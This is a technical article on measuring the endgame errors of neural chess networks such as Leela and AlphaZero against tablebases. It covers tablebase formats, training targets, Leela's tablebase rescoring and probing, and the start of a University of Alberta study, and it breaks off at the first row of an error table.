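# Endgame errors of neural chess networks measured against tablebases

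## What a tablebase records and what a chess network predicts

The endgame is the last phase of a chess game, when few pieces remain. Computers have solved the smallest endgames and stored the results in databases called endgame tablebases. A tablebase covers every possible position with a given set of pieces and gives each one a *tablebase value*, which is the win, draw or loss for the player to move if both sides play perfectly. Complete tablebases exist for up to seven pieces, counting both kings. Chess as a whole, which starts with 32 pieces, remains unsolved.

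A neural chess network has no such table, so it has to estimate the result of a position. AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random play, and then beat Stockfish 8, a leading conventional engine of 2017. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program trained in a similar way, on computing time donated by volunteers. Researchers have also built transformers, the type of network behind language models, that pick a move without looking ahead. Anyone can check these networks' judgments against a tablebase in positions with seven pieces or fewer, but not in the middlegame, where nobody knows the correct result.

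Endgames have short codes that list White's pieces in capitals and Black's in lowercase, so KQkr means king and queen against king and rook.

### Working backwards from mate

A program that generates a tablebase starts with every position in which the player to move is checkmated. Any position with a move into one of these is a win in one half-move (a half-move, or ply, is a single turn by one player). A position is a loss in two half-moves if every legal move leads to such a win for the opponent. A position with at least one move into one of these losses is a win in three, and the program continues in this way until a pass finds no new wins or losses. Every position still unmarked is a draw, since neither player can force mate from there.

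Losses take more checking than wins because a position is lost only if every move fails, whereas one good move is enough to win. Ronald de Man, the programmer behind the widely used Syzygy tablebases, posts as syzygy in the forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (Koistinen and syzygy, 2026), where he explains how he checks for losses. Each pass collects candidate losses, which are positions with at least one move to a position that the previous pass found to be won for the opponent. The generator then checks every other move from each candidate, including captures, before it accepts the loss.

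A capture leads to a smaller table, which has to be built first. If Black's rook is captured in KQkr, for example, play continues in the three-piece table KQk. Promotions lead to a different table of the same size. According to *Op1*, from the free chess server Lichess, a complete eight-piece set would therefore start with all endgames without pawns, followed by those with one pawn, then two, and so on up to six. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce the number of other eight-piece endgames that KRPPPkrp depends on from 175 to 8, but it would give wrong results for some positions.

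This procedure assigns what game theorists call the minimax value, the result when each side always chooses what is best for itself. This value is exact, unlike an engine's evaluation. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) considered using a strong engine to label millions of human moves as right or wrong. They decided against it because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, and they saw no clear rule for deciding which difference in rating amounts to an error.

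The seven-piece Syzygy set appeared in 2018, after Bojun Guo spent five months computing it with de Man's software. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, it covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. Like all Syzygy tables, it leaves out positions in which a player may still castle.

### Distance, and the fifty-move rule

A program that only checks that each move preserves the win can move between won positions forever without winning the game. Tablebases therefore also store some measure of distance, and the common formats use different measures.

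DTM, the distance to mate, counts the moves to checkmate when the winner mates as quickly as possible and the loser holds out as long as possible. The Gaviota tablebases store DTM for endgames of up to five pieces, according to *Gaviota endgame tablebase probing*, part of the manual for the Python chess library python-chess. The library reports DTM in half-moves, as a positive number if the player to move is winning and a negative number if that player is losing. DTZ, the distance to zeroing, counts only as far as the next capture, pawn move or mate. The best move can differ between the two measures. A player who can either force mate in two or capture an undefended rook would play for the mate to minimize DTM, but take the rook to minimize DTZ, even if mate then comes a move later.

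DTZ exists because of the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. If nobody claims, the game is automatically drawn after 75 such moves, under Article 9 of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation. Each capture or pawn move resets the count to zero, which is why it is called a "zeroing" move. In some endgames the stronger side can force mate but needs more than fifty moves before the first capture or pawn move, so the rule turns the win into a draw. Such a position is called a *cursed win* for the stronger side and a *blessed loss* for the defender.

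Syzygy tables therefore distinguish five outcomes. python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* lists them as 2 for a win, 1 for a cursed win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a blessed loss and −2 for a loss. Each endgame has one file for these values, the WDL (win, draw, loss) table, and another for the DTZ figures. A DTZ between 1 and 100 half-moves marks a true win, and a DTZ above 100 marks a cursed win. If the next zeroing move is close but the fifty-move rule would allow a draw in a later phase, the table adds 100 to the distance, so a cursed win with a zeroing move eight half-moves away has a DTZ of 108.

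Any comparison of a network with Syzygy's figures has to account for the fifty-move count and for rounding. The tables assume that the count stands at zero. Suppose a position has a DTZ of 80 and the players have already made 30 half-moves without a capture or pawn move. The winner would need the count to reach 110, which is past the limit of 100, so the game is a draw, although the WDL table lists a win. DTZ can also be one half-move too low because of rounding, but the tables never round where it would change the result. In the manual's example, Black has a bare king and the move against a bishop and knight, and the DTZ is −53. Black moves first and White gives mate, so the true number of half-moves must be even, and it is 54.

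The fifty-move rule doesn't affect endgames with three or four pieces, because no forced mate in them takes as long as fifty moves. It begins to matter with five pieces. Anderson and colleagues studied positions from human games with up to six pieces and judged the rule's effect on their data negligible. The rule is a much larger concern for a study that looks for long wins.

### The state of eight-piece work

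Exact comparison is mostly limited to positions with seven pieces or fewer. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, nearly a hundred times the seven-piece total. Marc Bourzutschky and the Lichess developer Niklas Fiekas have put tables for some of them on Lichess, covering positions in which a white and a black pawn on the same file block each other's way to promotion. Neither of those pawns can promote until something has been captured, and a capture leads to the seven-piece tables, so Bourzutschky and Fiekas could avoid most of the eight-piece work described above. The set takes up 63 tebibytes. It records a third distance, DTC, which counts the moves to mate, a winning capture or a winning promotion, so an ordinary pawn move does not end the count.

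Lichess describes full eight-piece tables as not on the horizon, and de Man's figures support this. In May 2026 he released a generator that can in principle make them on ordinary hardware. The first results, in syzygy's posts in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, were six knights against a bare king and four knights against two rooks, which are very unlikely to arise in a game. Repeated pieces of one kind make a table many times smaller. The full set needs 2,520 tables and between 1.5 and 2 petabytes of storage. Urban Koistinen, another programmer in the thread, said he could afford to host the files. De Man said one machine would take "many decades" to generate the full set. At a month each, the 792 tables with exactly one pawn would alone take over sixty years.

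### Two heads and a search

An AlphaZero-style network takes a position as input and produces two outputs. The *policy head* gives each legal move a probability, and the *value head* predicts the result of the game. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), the value is a single number between −1 and 1, where 1 is a win, 0 is a draw and −1 is a loss. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes how Leela's newer networks give separate probabilities for win, draw and loss, and an estimate of how many moves the game has left. Subtracting the loss probability from the win probability gives a single value on the same −1 to 1 scale.

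The separate probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss carry more information than the single score. A dead draw and a position that each side wins half the time both score 0, and only the separate probabilities distinguish them. In an endgame, this distinction is most of what one wants to know.

A program can play the policy head's top move without searching, which is called playing the *raw policy*, but normally it runs Monte Carlo tree search first. Each step of the search, called a *simulation*, adds one position to a tree of possible continuations, evaluates it with the network and passes the value back along the moves that led there. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how the search can find a strong reply a few moves deep that overturns the network's initial evaluation.

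In training, the program plays whole games against itself using search. The policy head learns to imitate the search by predicting the share of visits each move received. The value head learns from the final result of each game, which the program attaches to every position that occurred in it. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes this labeling procedure step by step. If the program reaches a won pawn endgame on move 60 but then makes a mistake that lets the game end in a draw, the won position enters the training data as a draw.

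Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection*, a University of Alberta thesis that tests Leela against tablebases, gives the quantity that AlphaZero's training minimises:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the value head's prediction, π is the search's visit shares, p is the policy head's probabilities, and θ is the network's weights. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large. The formula has no tablebase term.

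### Expected result and tablebase value

The value head therefore estimates something other than the tablebase value. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes it as the expected outcome of the game. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) specifies that this is the expected outcome under AlphaZero's current policy, meaning that the game continues with AlphaZero's own imperfect moves on both sides.

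Take a class of won positions that look alike to the network, and suppose that in games against itself it wins 70% of them and draws the rest. If the value head outputs v for all of them, its average penalty is

0.7 × (1 − v)² + 0.3 × v²

and the penalty is smallest at v = 0.70, where it comes to 0.21. At v = 1, the tablebase value, it is 0.30. Training thus pushes the network away from the right answer and towards 0.70. (With separate outputs, the best prediction would be 0.70 for a win, 0.30 for a draw and nothing for a loss.) Nothing has gone wrong in the training. A prediction of 0.70 is an accurate statement about how the network's games from these positions end.

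Even for a network of superhuman strength, the difference cannot disappear everywhere, though in some endgames it very nearly does. Martin Müller of the University of Alberta used a simple argument for this in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk based on work by Haque, Husna and colleagues. When such programs play themselves, sometimes White wins and sometimes Black, but perfect players starting from the same position would get the same result every time.

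A network's predicted value can also match the tablebase value when the players make frequent errors. For example, if each side goes wrong and loses 15% of the time from a drawn position, the average result is 0, the same as the tablebase value.

The gap between the tablebase and the network therefore has two parts. Write t for the tablebase value, μ for the true average result of self-play from a position and v for the network's output. Then

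t − v = (t − μ) + (μ − v)

If t = 1, μ = 0.70 and v = 0.55, the total gap, t − v, is 0.45. Imperfect play accounts for 0.30 of it (t − μ), and prediction error accounts for the other 0.15 (μ − v). Only the prediction error is a failure at the task the network was trained on. A tablebase lookup is enough to calculate the total gap, but separating its two parts requires playing many games from the position to measure μ, which takes far more computing.

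Both parts have known causes in the training itself. During self-play the program adds random noise to its move choices so that the games vary, which means that μ describes a slightly more careless player than the one that turns up for a tournament. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes a queue of training games from which old games drop out as new ones arrive, so some of the results come from earlier and weaker versions of the network. As for the prediction, *Targeted Search Control* points out how few independent results the value head gets. A game of 100 moves by each side provides 200 targets for the policy head and a single result, repeated 200 times, for the value head. An unusual endgame may turn up in only a handful of games. (Rescoring, the practice of replacing self-play results with tablebase results before training, changes the target itself.)

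Müller's talk gives an example from Go, a game for which mathematicians can solve certain constructed endgames exactly. In one of these, the player to move has a forced win, but KataGo, a strong Go program of the AlphaZero type, estimated the chance of winning at 30 to 34% and had not found the winning move after 200,000 simulations. An accurate forecast of KataGo's own results from this position might well be that low, since a program that cannot find the winning move will not win many of those games.

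### Move errors, value errors and conversion failures

"The network misjudged the endgame" can mean at least three things, and readers often assume that a study of one is a study of another.

A *move error* is a move that changes the tablebase value from win to draw or loss, or from draw to loss. Haque uses this definition for Leela, and Anderson and colleagues use it for humans. Both exclude lost positions, where no move can make the result worse. The definition ignores how quickly a program wins, so mating in 40 moves when mate in 4 was available is not an error if every move kept the win. It also ignores how difficult a move makes the game for the opponent. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a player with two drawing moves, only one of which sets the opponent a hard problem. Choosing the other could reasonably count as a mistake, and they discuss a softer definition along those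 lines, but they keep the strict one.

A *value error* is a difference between the value head's output and the tablebase value. A *conversion failure* is a failure to win a game from a won position.

An invented position illustrates the difference between what a tablebase records and what a network predicts. It is a KQkr ending with White to move, in which Kd5 wins and every other move, including the tempting check Qh8+, only draws. Two networks evaluate the position, and each plays the move its policy rates highest, without search.

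| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Win / draw / loss | 0.62 / 0.35 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Expected result | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Gap to the tablebase value of 1 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Policy probability of Kd5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Policy probability of Qh8+ | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Move played | Kd5 (keeps the win) | Qh8+ (throws it away) |

Network A plays the right move despite a large value error, while Network B evaluates the position almost exactly but plays a move that turns a win into a draw. The two heads of a real network can differ in accuracy like this because they learn from different targets. Haque found positions in which Leela's policy head chose correctly while its value head was well off. Search might correct Network B's choice. If its value head is as accurate one move later, it will rate the position after Qh8+ close to a draw, and the simulations will shift to Kd5.

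Network A has not won the game yet either, and may need 40 good moves in a row to do so. If it makes a move error 1% of the time, independently on each move, the probability that it gets through all 40 without one is 0.99^40, or about 67%. Even this small error rate per move would therefore make it fail to win about a third of such games, assuming that the opponent never makes a mistake that restores the win.

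A network playing White can also fail to win even though each of its moves keeps the win if the fifty-move count is ignored. This happens when it moves its king and queen in circles until Black claims a draw under the fifty-move rule. One of those moves did change the outcome, because it left too few moves to force the win before the limit. A test that looks up each position as if the count were zero will miss that move and score the play as perfect. The value head helps little here. If it rates every won position at 0.99, the search can't use that value to pick the one nearer to mate. Leela's estimate of the moves left can at least distinguish a short win from a long one.

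### From a probability to a verdict

The raw policy's top move is either a move error or not, but the value head outputs a number, so someone has to choose the lowest value that counts as a win before reporting that a network "took a win for a draw".

For the earlier class of won positions with an output of 0.70, the same network gets every position right if outputs above 0.65 count as predicted wins, and every position wrong if the threshold is 0.75. Choosing the most likely of the three outcomes also imposes a threshold, though a less visible one. For example, win, draw and loss probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 count as a draw, but moving 0.06 from draw to win changes the prediction to a win. Lowering the threshold also causes more true draws to be counted as wins, so a study that reports errors only on won positions can make a network look arbitrarily accurate.

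Averaging the size of the gap requires no cutoff, but it hides how the errors are distributed. An average gap of 0.1 may mean that every position is off by 0.1, or that nine positions in ten are perfect and the network scores the tenth, a win, as a dead draw. For most purposes in chess, a network with the second pattern is riskier to trust. The full spread of outputs, shown separately for won and drawn positions, is more informative than either summary.

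### Which positions to count

An error rate also depends on which positions are counted. Haque generated every legal position of the small endgames in the study, counting mirror images and colour-swapped copies once, and then kept only those in which the legal moves lead to at least two different results. In the other positions, no move can be an error, so including them lowers the error rate. If a program makes 3,000 errors in a million positions, its error rate is 0.3%. If it could not have gone wrong in 400,000 of those positions, removing them raises the rate to 0.5%.

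Some endgames are nearly useless for testing a value head. By Haque's count, 99.995% of KBkb positions (king and bishop each) are draws, so a network that predicted a draw every time would score almost perfectly. In KQkq (king and queen each), 57.8% of positions are draws, so the same network would be wrong about 42% of the time.

"Every legal position" includes many that no game could produce. In one of de Man's eight-piece examples, two knights give check at the same time, which no single move can bring about, as a reader of the thread noticed. De Man had noticed this too, but he keeps such positions so that his totals match other people's, and he asks where he would stop if he began removing them. Training on games does not reward a network for judging these positions well.

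The alternative is to take positions from games. Anderson and colleagues searched about 200 million amateur games and a million by top players for positions with six pieces or fewer. After removing lost positions, they had 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. Each position counts as many times as it occurred. Such a sample reflects what players meet, which depends partly on their habits, such as steering towards endgames they understand. It also mixes very different tasks. Positions with exactly one bad move and positions with exactly one good move were both especially common. With 20 legal moves, a player who moves at random errs 5% of the time in the first kind and 95% of the time in the second.

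A network's error rate over all legal positions can differ from its rate over positions that occur in games. The Lichess eight-piece tables, for example, hold about 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions but roughly half of the eight-piece endgames that players reach. If a network made move errors on 1% of the positions in those tables and on 5% of all other eight-piece positions, its error rate would be 4.9% over all legal eight-piece positions and about 3% over those from games.

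## How tablebases enter Leela's training and search

Leela's developers rescore self-play games before training, replacing some of the results with those from tablebases. During play, the engine can also look up positions in tablebases as it searches, which chess programmers call *probing*. A network trained on rescored games has already learned from some of the tablebase results used to test it, and an engine that probes can look up those results during the test.

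### Rescoring one game

The *temperature* setting controls how random Leela's moves are in self-play. A random move late in a game can spoil the result, which is also the label for every earlier position. In a reply to Uski (2023), in *Stockfish don't need tablebases. Is reason this?*, Dietrich Kappe, who has trained several networks for Leela, gave this as the reason for rescoring. He added that AlphaZero had done without rescoring.

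The project began testing the method in September 2018. According to *TB Rescoring* (killrducky, 2018), volunteers' computers still played games without tablebases and sent them to the server. The server read through each game until it came to a "WDL entry", a position with five or fewer pieces in which neither side can castle and the last move was a capture or a pawn move. The fifty-move count is zero in such a position, so the WDL table gives an exact answer. The server changed the result of every position up to that point to the tablebase result. At each later entry, it did the same for the positions since the previous entry.

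In an invented game, White captures a knight on move 60 and reaches KRPkr, which is won. White advances the pawn on move 66 and keeps the win, but plays a rook move on move 71 that lets Black draw. Black captures the pawn on move 78, and the game ends in a draw on move 90.

| Part of the game | Tablebase value | Label from self-play | Label after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to the capture on move 60 | Unknown for most of it | Draw | White wins |
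| From there to the pawn advance on move 66 | White wins | Draw | White wins |
| From there to the error on move 71 | White wins | Draw | Draw |
| From the error to Black's capture on move 78 | Draw | Draw | Draw |
| From there to the end | Draw | Draw | Draw |

Rescoring changes 132 labels in this game, reaching back to the starting position. The server labels each stretch of the game with the result at its end, so rescoring leaves the nine won positions between the pawn advance and the error labeled as draws. killrducky gives no rule for positions after the last entry, so on this description they keep the game's result.

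That makes a larger difference in endgames without pawns. Suppose a game enters KQkr through a capture. The next entry requires another capture, so it never comes if White plays fifty moves without winning the rook. Rescoring labels the whole run-up to the ending a win, but the hundred or so positions inside it stay in the training data as draws, even though White may have been winning in nearly all of them. In such endgames, rescoring teaches the network more about which endings to aim for than about how to judge positions within them.

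Rescoring also changes what the value head predicts. Suppose the class of won positions from the previous section, which the network won 70% of the time and otherwise drew, arises directly from captures that leave five pieces. Rescoring raises their average label from 0.70 to 1, so the best prediction also becomes 1. If half of all games from a middlegame position reach a won ending and half reach a drawn one, the best prediction for that position becomes 0.5, even if Leela would fail to win some of the won endings. The value head now comes close to predicting the result of a game in which Leela plays both sides until five pieces remain and a perfect player takes over.

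For these positions, rescoring removes most of the gap caused by imperfect play, t − μ, from the training target. If a network trained on rescored data still evaluates a won position just reached by a capture at 0.6, wrong labels are an unlikely cause. Its training data may contain too few positions of that kind, or it may be unable to distinguish them from draws. Wrong labels remain a possible cause deep inside a long ending, as the KQkr case shows.

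In later runs, the game result is only part of the training target. Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019) describes an experiment that added the search's evaluation of each position to the target. Leela Chess Zero's *End of era* (2019) reports that T60, the large run that began in July 2019, adopted the idea. Rescoring corrects the game result but not the search's evaluation. If that evaluation made up a fifth of the target and was 0.6 for a won position, the target would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92.

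The policy head learns from the search's visit shares, which the procedure killrducky describes does not change. In a small run called test51, the developers tried to teach the policy head directly by giving extra weight to moves that do well by DTZ, hoping that Leela would finish endgames faster. Leela Chess Zero reports that they switched this off because it worked badly with another change, which shortened the search on obvious moves. A rescored network's move choices in an endgame therefore come mostly from its own search.

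Some users reported that the early rescored networks were slow to finish won games. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, one user complained that a network from test30, the first rescored run, played aimlessly in a queen ending with only three pieces left. Another replied that this was a side effect of rescoring, and that Leela would shuffle its pieces until just before the fifty-move limit and then win. Eric Bonneau asked in the same thread whether a network that learns the result early would still learn the final steps. These are impressions from a few games, but they are consistent with the rescoring procedure, which gives a game with forty aimless moves before the next capture the same label as one that is won at once.

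### Which networks learned from rescored games

Leela's early training run test30 used tablebases of up to five pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in January* (2019) reports that test40 (T40) extended this to six. T40.T8.610, a branch of test40, was trained further with seven-piece rescoring. In May 2019 it won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) against Stockfish, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*.

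The evidence that T60, T82 and the later transformer networks were trained on rescored games is more general. Kappe wrote in January 2023 that Leela's data had been rescored "for quite some time". David Chanin, whose 2022 notebooks demonstrate Leela's training tools, writes that all of its best networks use rescoring, with tables of five, six or seven pieces. The rescoring program has also stayed in use. The developers moved it from a separate branch into the main code, as Leela Chess Zero's release notes announced, at about the time the engine gained full support for the BT3 and BT4 transformers. *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0* made it usable by outside tools. It is reasonable to assume that T60, T82 and the transformers learned from rescored games, but none of these statements names any of these networks or gives the number of pieces in the tables used for it.

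A run's name also isn't enough to tell whether a network learned from tablebase-corrected results, because rescoring is applied to stored games before training. According to *Networks and Runs*, the official runs learn from their own self-play games, and community members train other networks on the same games. Two networks can therefore learn from identical games even if only one of them uses corrected results.

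*Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021), the conference paper on the Alberta tests, describes Leela as a copy of AlphaZero. This is accurate for the self-play, but readers of such descriptions can easily miss that, in Leela's training, the z in AlphaZero's training formula is no longer always the result of the game.

Tablebase results have spread beyond Leela as well. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) announced that Stockfish would train on Leela's data. Uski quotes a description of one later Stockfish network whose makers rescored with all the six-piece tables and about 600 gigabytes of the seven-piece ones. (Stockfish's evaluations in turn supplied the labels for some of the transformers that play without search.)

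It is hard to say how much rescoring improved Leela's endgames. T40.T8.610 was also ahead of the main run, test40, in its schedule of learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the network. Once test40 had caught up, the developers could no longer tell which was stronger. Leela Chess Zero also tried the alternative of making no random moves in the endgame, but the resulting run, test53, was clearly weaker than the one before it. Although this was a single trial with a small network, it suggests that the randomness is worth keeping and that correcting the results afterwards is the better fix.

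### Won on paper: version 0.17

Lc0, the program that runs Leela's networks, first used tablebases during play in version 0.17. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.17.0-rc1 has been released* (2018) announced this feature on 19 August, and the developers wanted the version ready for a championship on chess.com. Lc0 could read the WDL tables but not DTZ, so it could look up only positions right after a capture or a pawn move, and the network had to evaluate all the others.

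Four days later, Leela Chess Zero's *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* described how this affected Leela's play. In its example, Leela has a large advantage with seven pieces on the board and rates its chance of winning at 99%. It gives away a piece to reach a six-piece position that the table lists as won, because that counts as 100%. From the next move on, it has no table to consult, and the six-piece position may be very hard to win. The developers wrote that such games often ended in draws or losses, when Leela without any tables would have won or drawn them.

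The search compared a 99% forecast of how Leela's own games end with a 100% that assumed perfect play. If Leela, without the tablebase, would win that six-piece position only half the time and draw the rest, an accurate forecast would have been 50%, and Leela would have kept the piece. The tablebase result was correct, but using it made the decision worse because Leela couldn't follow up with perfect play.

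Even so, the tables improved Leela's play on average, according to the same post. The DTZ code was written but untested, so the developers left it out of the championship version. They considered asking the organizers to switch off Leela's tables for the season, but thought they probably wouldn't.

De Man had warned programmers about the same problem in *syzygy question (for Ronald)*. He wrote that an engine needs some special treatment once the game has reached a tablebase position, because otherwise "all won positions look the same".

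### Lookup at the root and in the tree

Leela gained DTZ support on 24 September 2018, in mooskagh's *v0.18.0 rc1*. The engine uses it at the *root*, the position on the board. When that position is in the tables, the engine can look up every legal move and rule out those that spoil the result. The lookup accounts for the fifty-move count, so it also excludes moves that the WDL table lists as wins but that would take too long to reach the next capture or pawn move.

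The first version had a bug in its DTZ code that could let Leela draw a won position by repeating it three times. The Leela Chess Zero project released a fix on 2 October.

In *How texel probes endgame tablebases*, a discussion among engine programmers, one of them argues that always playing the move with the lowest DTZ produces ugly play and more complaints from users. Stockfish at that time relied on its search to make progress, with the DTZ filter as a guarantee in case the search failed. Lc0 leaves the choice to the user through its SyzygyFastPlay option, which restricts the network to the winning moves with the shortest DTZ. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists the option as off by default, which gives the network more winning moves to choose from. Lc0 also adds a bonus of up to 0.03 for shorter games once the value passes 0.80.

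revoof describes the DTZ files as optional but necessary for winning complicated endings reliably. Someone who installs only the WDL files has tables "switched on" and still has no guarantee of progress.

During search, the WDL tables supply exact values for positions that arise from captures and pawn moves. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't make full use of these values because it averages them with the results of other moves. Suppose a table confirms that one of White's moves wins. That move has received 10 of 100 simulations, and the other 90 simulations average 0.2. The position is worth exactly 1, but the search averages it to 0.28. More simulations would shift towards the winning move and raise the average, though slowly.

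In the discussion *Lc0 v18 rc2 for 2080 Syzygy implementation* (2018), a poster called Milos thought that averaging made exact values at the ends of the tree nearly useless. Christopher Whittington replied that the search could pass proven wins and losses back without averaging, much as a tablebase generator does. Another poster said the developers were already working on this under the name "certainty propagation". Lc0 now has a similar rule, StickyEndgames, which is on by default. When the search finds a position that ends the game, such as checkmate, the rule lets the position one move earlier take the exact result instead of an average.

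### What a test with tables measures

In October 2018 Kai Laskos tested Lc0 from 50 won six-piece positions and posted the results in the same thread. Playing without tables against a development version of Stockfish that had them, Lc0 won 6, drew 38 and lost 6, a score of 50%. With six-piece tables, it played another set of 400 won positions against Stockfish 8 and won every one.

Differences in opponents and positions can't explain such a large contrast. The tables had removed every losing or drawing move from the network's choice, without making it a better judge of six-piece endgames. Any network with the same tables, even a very poor one, should score about as well, so a test that starts from a won or drawn position inside the tables checks whether the lookup code works.

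In lost positions, however, the lookup cannot filter out any moves, because they all lose. The engine still has to find the moves that give its opponent the most trouble, so the result depends partly on its own evaluation. From 50 lost positions against Stockfish 8 without tables, Leela with tables saved 13, Stockfish 8 with tables saved 15, and the development version saved 23.

Tables also affect whole games. Later in the thread, Laskos played Leela against Stockfish 8 with and without six-piece tables, at a fifth of a second per move. Over 1,000 games each, Leela scored 32.5% with tables and 26.9% without, a gain of about 47 Elo points. A player rated 47 points above an opponent has an expected score of 57%. The network came from a training run that predated rescoring.

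Laskos also tested Leela, with tables, against Arasan, a weaker engine. Leela scored 86.8% in games from the opening, at a second per move, but only 45.5% from a set of late endgames. Laskos concluded that it underperformed in endgames by about 360 Elo points. That figure is probably too high, because most of the positions were wins for one side and each engine played both sides. If both engines win their won positions, the score is 50% regardless of their difference in strength. A score below 50% still means that Arasan handled these endgames slightly better.

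### The discussion of April 2020

Eighteen months later, the question came up again in the forum thread *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (123, 2020). One participant proposed checking all of Leela's training games against seven-piece tables and correcting their results, apparently unaware that the project had been rescoring games since 2018.

glbchess64, a user who ran engine tests, thought the premise was out of date. Leela had played endgames badly before T40, he wrote, but since then its results had been good and only the style was ugly. Leela gives pieces away when it expects the same result without them. Kappe took the same view. T40 was the second run with rescoring, so the timing fits, but other parts of the training had changed too.

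glbchess64's evidence came from sets of positions that another user had collected from human games and sorted by the number of pieces, from 6 to 32. With no search beyond a single evaluation per move, a network called SV-3010 did better against Stockfish in openings and endgames than in middlegames. In a second test Leela had 1,000 simulations per move and Stockfish a million positions, and the pattern was the same but weaker.

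Warren D. Smith objected that this made no sense, since Stockfish with tablebases plays six-piece endings perfectly. glbchess64 answered that the tests ran without tablebases, and that an endgame experiment with them would be nonsense. The tests also ran without tablebase *adjudication*, in which the program that manages a match looks up the position, stops the game and awards the result. With adjudication on, an engine gets the full point for reaching a won six-piece position without having to play it out, so the results don't show whether it would have failed to win. glbchess64 allowed a game to end early only for mate, stalemate, threefold repetition or insufficient material.

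Smith also pointed out that Stockfish's programmers had left out a lot of endgame knowledge because they could count on tables. Switching tables off for both sides therefore takes away something Stockfish was built to use. glbchess64 later suggested testing Stockfish with and without tables, keeping Leela's off in both cases. Comparing how well the networks and engines evaluate positions unaided requires disabling both the tables and the adjudication. Someone choosing an engine for a tournament would want the tables on.

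In practice, glbchess64 estimated that tablebases gave Leela only about 10 Elo points, or an expected score of 51.4%. Most of that gain came from queen endings with few pieces, which are rare. Stockfish gained a similar 10.55 points in a test of nearly 26,000 games at about a minute per side, quoted in *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test*. Laskos had measured a much larger gain for Leela, 47 points, in 2018. Later networks were better and trained partly on tablebase results, so they probably had less to gain from looking them up. However, the size of the decline is uncertain because Laskos used very fast games and a different opponent, and glbchess64 didn't explain how he got his number.

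A small gain in whole games is weak evidence of how well a network plays endgames. Jack Lo, another participant, tested engines on 100 endgame puzzles. A network from test30 solved 64 without tablebases and 68 with them. A newer one based on T60 solved 74 without tablebases, and Stockfish 11 solved 97. glbchess64 objected that puzzles tend to reward deep calculation, which favors Stockfish, while practical endgames more often require a plan. The results still show that a better network can help more than tablebases do, since tablebases help only when seven or fewer pieces are on the board or the search can reach such a position.

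### Settings that a report has to give

To compare two tests of "Leela" in the same endgame, a reader needs to know the following details, all of which can differ between tests.

1. The exact network, and the run whose games it learned from. A version number for Lc0 identifies the search program but not the network, which is a separate file.

2. Whether anyone rescored those games, and with how many pieces. If the value target also included search evaluations, their share belongs here too.

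3. Which tables each engine could read during play, with WDL and DTZ files listed separately, and whether the match program used tablebases to end games.

4. The search method and its budget. Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.0-rc1* offers four methods: the classic search, a new one still in preview, and two that rely on the value head or the policy head. Simulations per move are a better unit than seconds, which depend on the hardware and on the size of the network. One participant in the 2020 thread got 125,000 in the first second with a small network and regarded tests at 1 or 1,000 as useless for judging real play. They are still the right tests for the network's own judgment, which a large search can hide.

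5. The position history. Leela's networks take in the seven previous positions as well as the current one. A position set up from a tablebase has no previous positions, and by default Lc0 makes them up. The tablebase value is the same whatever came before, but the network's output may not be.

6. The half-move clock, which is the fifty-move count at the start of the test. If it isn't zero, the test needs DTZ as well as WDL to find the true result. The network also reads the clock as part of its input. Kappe, who trained an endgame-only network called Ender, found that varying the clock in its starting positions improved its evaluations of drawn endgames more than anything else he had tried.

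## Leela on every position of selected small endgames

In 2021, Haque, working with Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller at the University of Alberta, had Leela choose one move in each of about 20.7 million endgame positions and checked every choice against a tablebase. The test covered nine endgames with three or four pieces and included every position in them where a wrong move was possible, so the error counts are complete.

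### How the test worked

Haque ran version 0.27 of Lc0 with two networks from the T60 run. The strong one, number 608927, had a self-play rating of 3062 and was the best T60 network up to 2 May 2021. The weak one, number 600060, had a rating of 1717 and dates from the start of the run, after 60 updates from random play. The weak network is also smaller, with 24 blocks of layers instead of 30, and lacks separate win, draw and loss outputs, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training.

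Haque tested each network's raw policy, and then the network with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations per move. Leela uses 800 in self-play training. Haque switched off a feature, which AlphaZero lacks, that makes Lc0 abandon unpromising moves early, and ran the search on a single thread so that it would always choose the same move in a given position.

The three-piece endgames were KPk, KQk and KRk (P is a pawn, R a rook). Haque chose four-piece endgames with two pieces on each side in which both sides win a reasonable number of positions: KQkq, KQkr, KRkr, KPkp, KPkq and KPkr. This rule excluded KQkb, for example, because the side with the bishop never wins. Testing KQkq alone took 30 days.

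The counts below are of move errors, not failures to convert a win. Haque did not establish how often Leela would draw under the fifty-move rule despite playing only moves that kept the win.

### The error counts

| Endgame | Positions | Weak, raw policy | Weak, 1,600 | Strong, raw policy | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 390 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
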